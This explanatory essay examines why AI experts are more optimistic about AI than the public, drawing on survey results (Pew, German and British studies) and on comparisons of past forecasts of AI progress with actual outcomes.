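AI experts have more to gain from AI than most people do, because its growth raises demand for their skills. In Pew's survey, 76% of the experts expected to benefit personally. A cashier has less reason for optimism, even if she agrees with them about what AI will be able to do.

In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public whether companies should be free to train AI on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Among practitioners, 31% were in favour, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin raise the possibility that practitioners have a conflict of interest, since their jobs are often lucrative and free access to data could help their careers.

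Loakman and Lin recruited their sample through mailing lists, social media and a website where people swap surveys, so it is weak evidence about the public. The larger London survey doesn't show the same gap. About 25% of industry researchers thought companies should be able to use any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. But a quarter of the public didn't know, and excluding them raises the public's figure to 27%.

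Comparing experts in business with those in universities is a rough test of money's effect on their views. In the London survey, researchers in firms were more likely than academics to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But the eight-point difference between Pew's business and university experts is small compared with the 38-point difference between university experts and the public. The test probably understates the effect of self-interest, because academics also have stakes, such as grants and reputations. Still, it does show that working for an AI company isn't the main reason for experts' optimism.

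### Who becomes an expert

People who expect great things from AI are more likely to spend their careers on it. Those who think it will ruin society will probably study something else, unless they want to help prevent the harm. The field would then attract mostly optimists, even if studying AI changed nobody's mind.

The results also depend partly on who counts as an expert. Both groups know a lot about AI, but the AI risk specialists in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gave high probabilities of catastrophe, while Pew's mix of engineers, business people and ethicists was mostly hopeful.

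Researchers could separate the effect of learning from that of self-selection by surveying students before they choose a subject and again several years later. If future AI researchers were already unusually optimistic at 18, their training would explain less of the gap. Brauner and colleagues mention a 2020 study in which computer science students trusted AI more than the public did, but a single comparison can't show whether the students learned that trust or had it before they began their studies.

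### Values and trust

The public and experts sometimes disagree even when they expect the same thing. In the German study, both groups thought AI would probably destroy many jobs, but the public rated that development at −34 and the experts at +3. An economist might welcome the end of dull work if new jobs follow, while someone who has spent 20 years in a warehouse might think first about paying the rent.

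This seems to conflict with the finding that the groups would mostly agree if they saw the same risks and benefits, but values also influence what people count as a benefit. The experts gave the destruction of jobs a benefit score of +13 and the public gave it −14, so part of the apparent difference in perception may be a difference in values.

Distrust of AI's makers could also lower the public's expectations. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* reports that American adults viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. But the experts Pew surveyed distrusted companies and the government nearly as much as the public did and were still optimistic. Distrust probably matters more to people who don't expect to benefit from AI themselves.

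### Different pictures of AI

Experts and the public may also mean different things by "AI". In Pew's surveys, 79% of experts thought Americans interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27% of adults said they did. The experts were probably counting film recommendations, navigation apps and spam filters, which many people don't think of as AI. Someone thinking of those tools will see more benefits in AI than someone picturing a robot or a chatbot that writes essays.

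The public may judge chatbots more favourably than AI in general. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, the median rating of chatbots was 60 out of 100, slightly on the side of benefit. In the 2023 British survey about AI in general, people who saw more risks than benefits outnumbered those who saw more benefits by two to one. The surveys also differ in date and sample, so the wording may explain only part of the gap.

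The German study is a better test because everyone rated the same specific statements. A modest gap remained, with group membership accounting for about 6% of the variation in people's average ratings. In Pew's surveys, experts and the public were still 40 points apart on medical care, a fairly concrete subject. Different pictures of AI probably widen the gap, but they probably aren't its main cause.

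None of these explanations accounts for the gap on its own. The best supported is that experts have had more useful experiences with AI, because the gap is mostly about AI's benefits. But the same pattern would appear if the people who became experts were those who already expected AI to be useful.

### Whose expectations have held up

Experts have predicted the pace of AI progress better than the public, though not especially well, which limits how much weight their greater optimism deserves. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, as what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months.

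Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, but he admits that his own forecasts were too slow. The period is also short, and when progress speeds up, everyone who predicted rapid progress looks wise, whether they had good reasons or were just enthusiastic. Company leaders could also see unreleased models, an advantage that has little to do with judgement.

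Experts' earlier forecasts did better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged the predictions about right overall as of the year after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI's forecasters, who were unusually worried about AI, also did fairly well on 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on a test of very hard mathematics was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. Their larger errors were in the direction Todd describes, as they underestimated progress on simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and on Cybench, a test of hacking skills (62% forecast, 82% actual).

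In the German study, the public expected less than the experts did from AI in health, teaching and ordinary assistance. But it leaned towards thinking that AI would be more intelligent than humans within ten years (+18), while the experts leaned slightly against it (−6). AI has progressed far faster than the experts expected, so the public may turn out to be closer on this point.

### Predicting progress and judging danger

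Someone could correctly predict what AI will be able to do, down to every test score, and still be wrong about its effects, such as how quickly businesses will change. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania grants that people who expected AI to improve quickly were right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are.

To judge danger, a forecaster also has to predict whether advanced systems will pursue harmful goals, whether criminals will get hold of them, and whether governments and companies will react in time. An engineer's knowledge helps with the first question but much less with the other two. Nobody can check a probability of extinction the way they can check a forecast of a test result.

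Even so, a poor record of forecasting AI progress should sometimes change a person's estimate of the danger. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100. Suppose, for illustration, that one of them reached this figure by giving a 20% chance that sufficiently powerful AI would exist by then, and a 1.9% chance that it would cause extinction if it did. If recent progress persuades her to raise the first number to 90%, her overall estimate rises to about 1.7%, more than four times as high, even though she hasn't changed her mind about how dangerous such a system would be.
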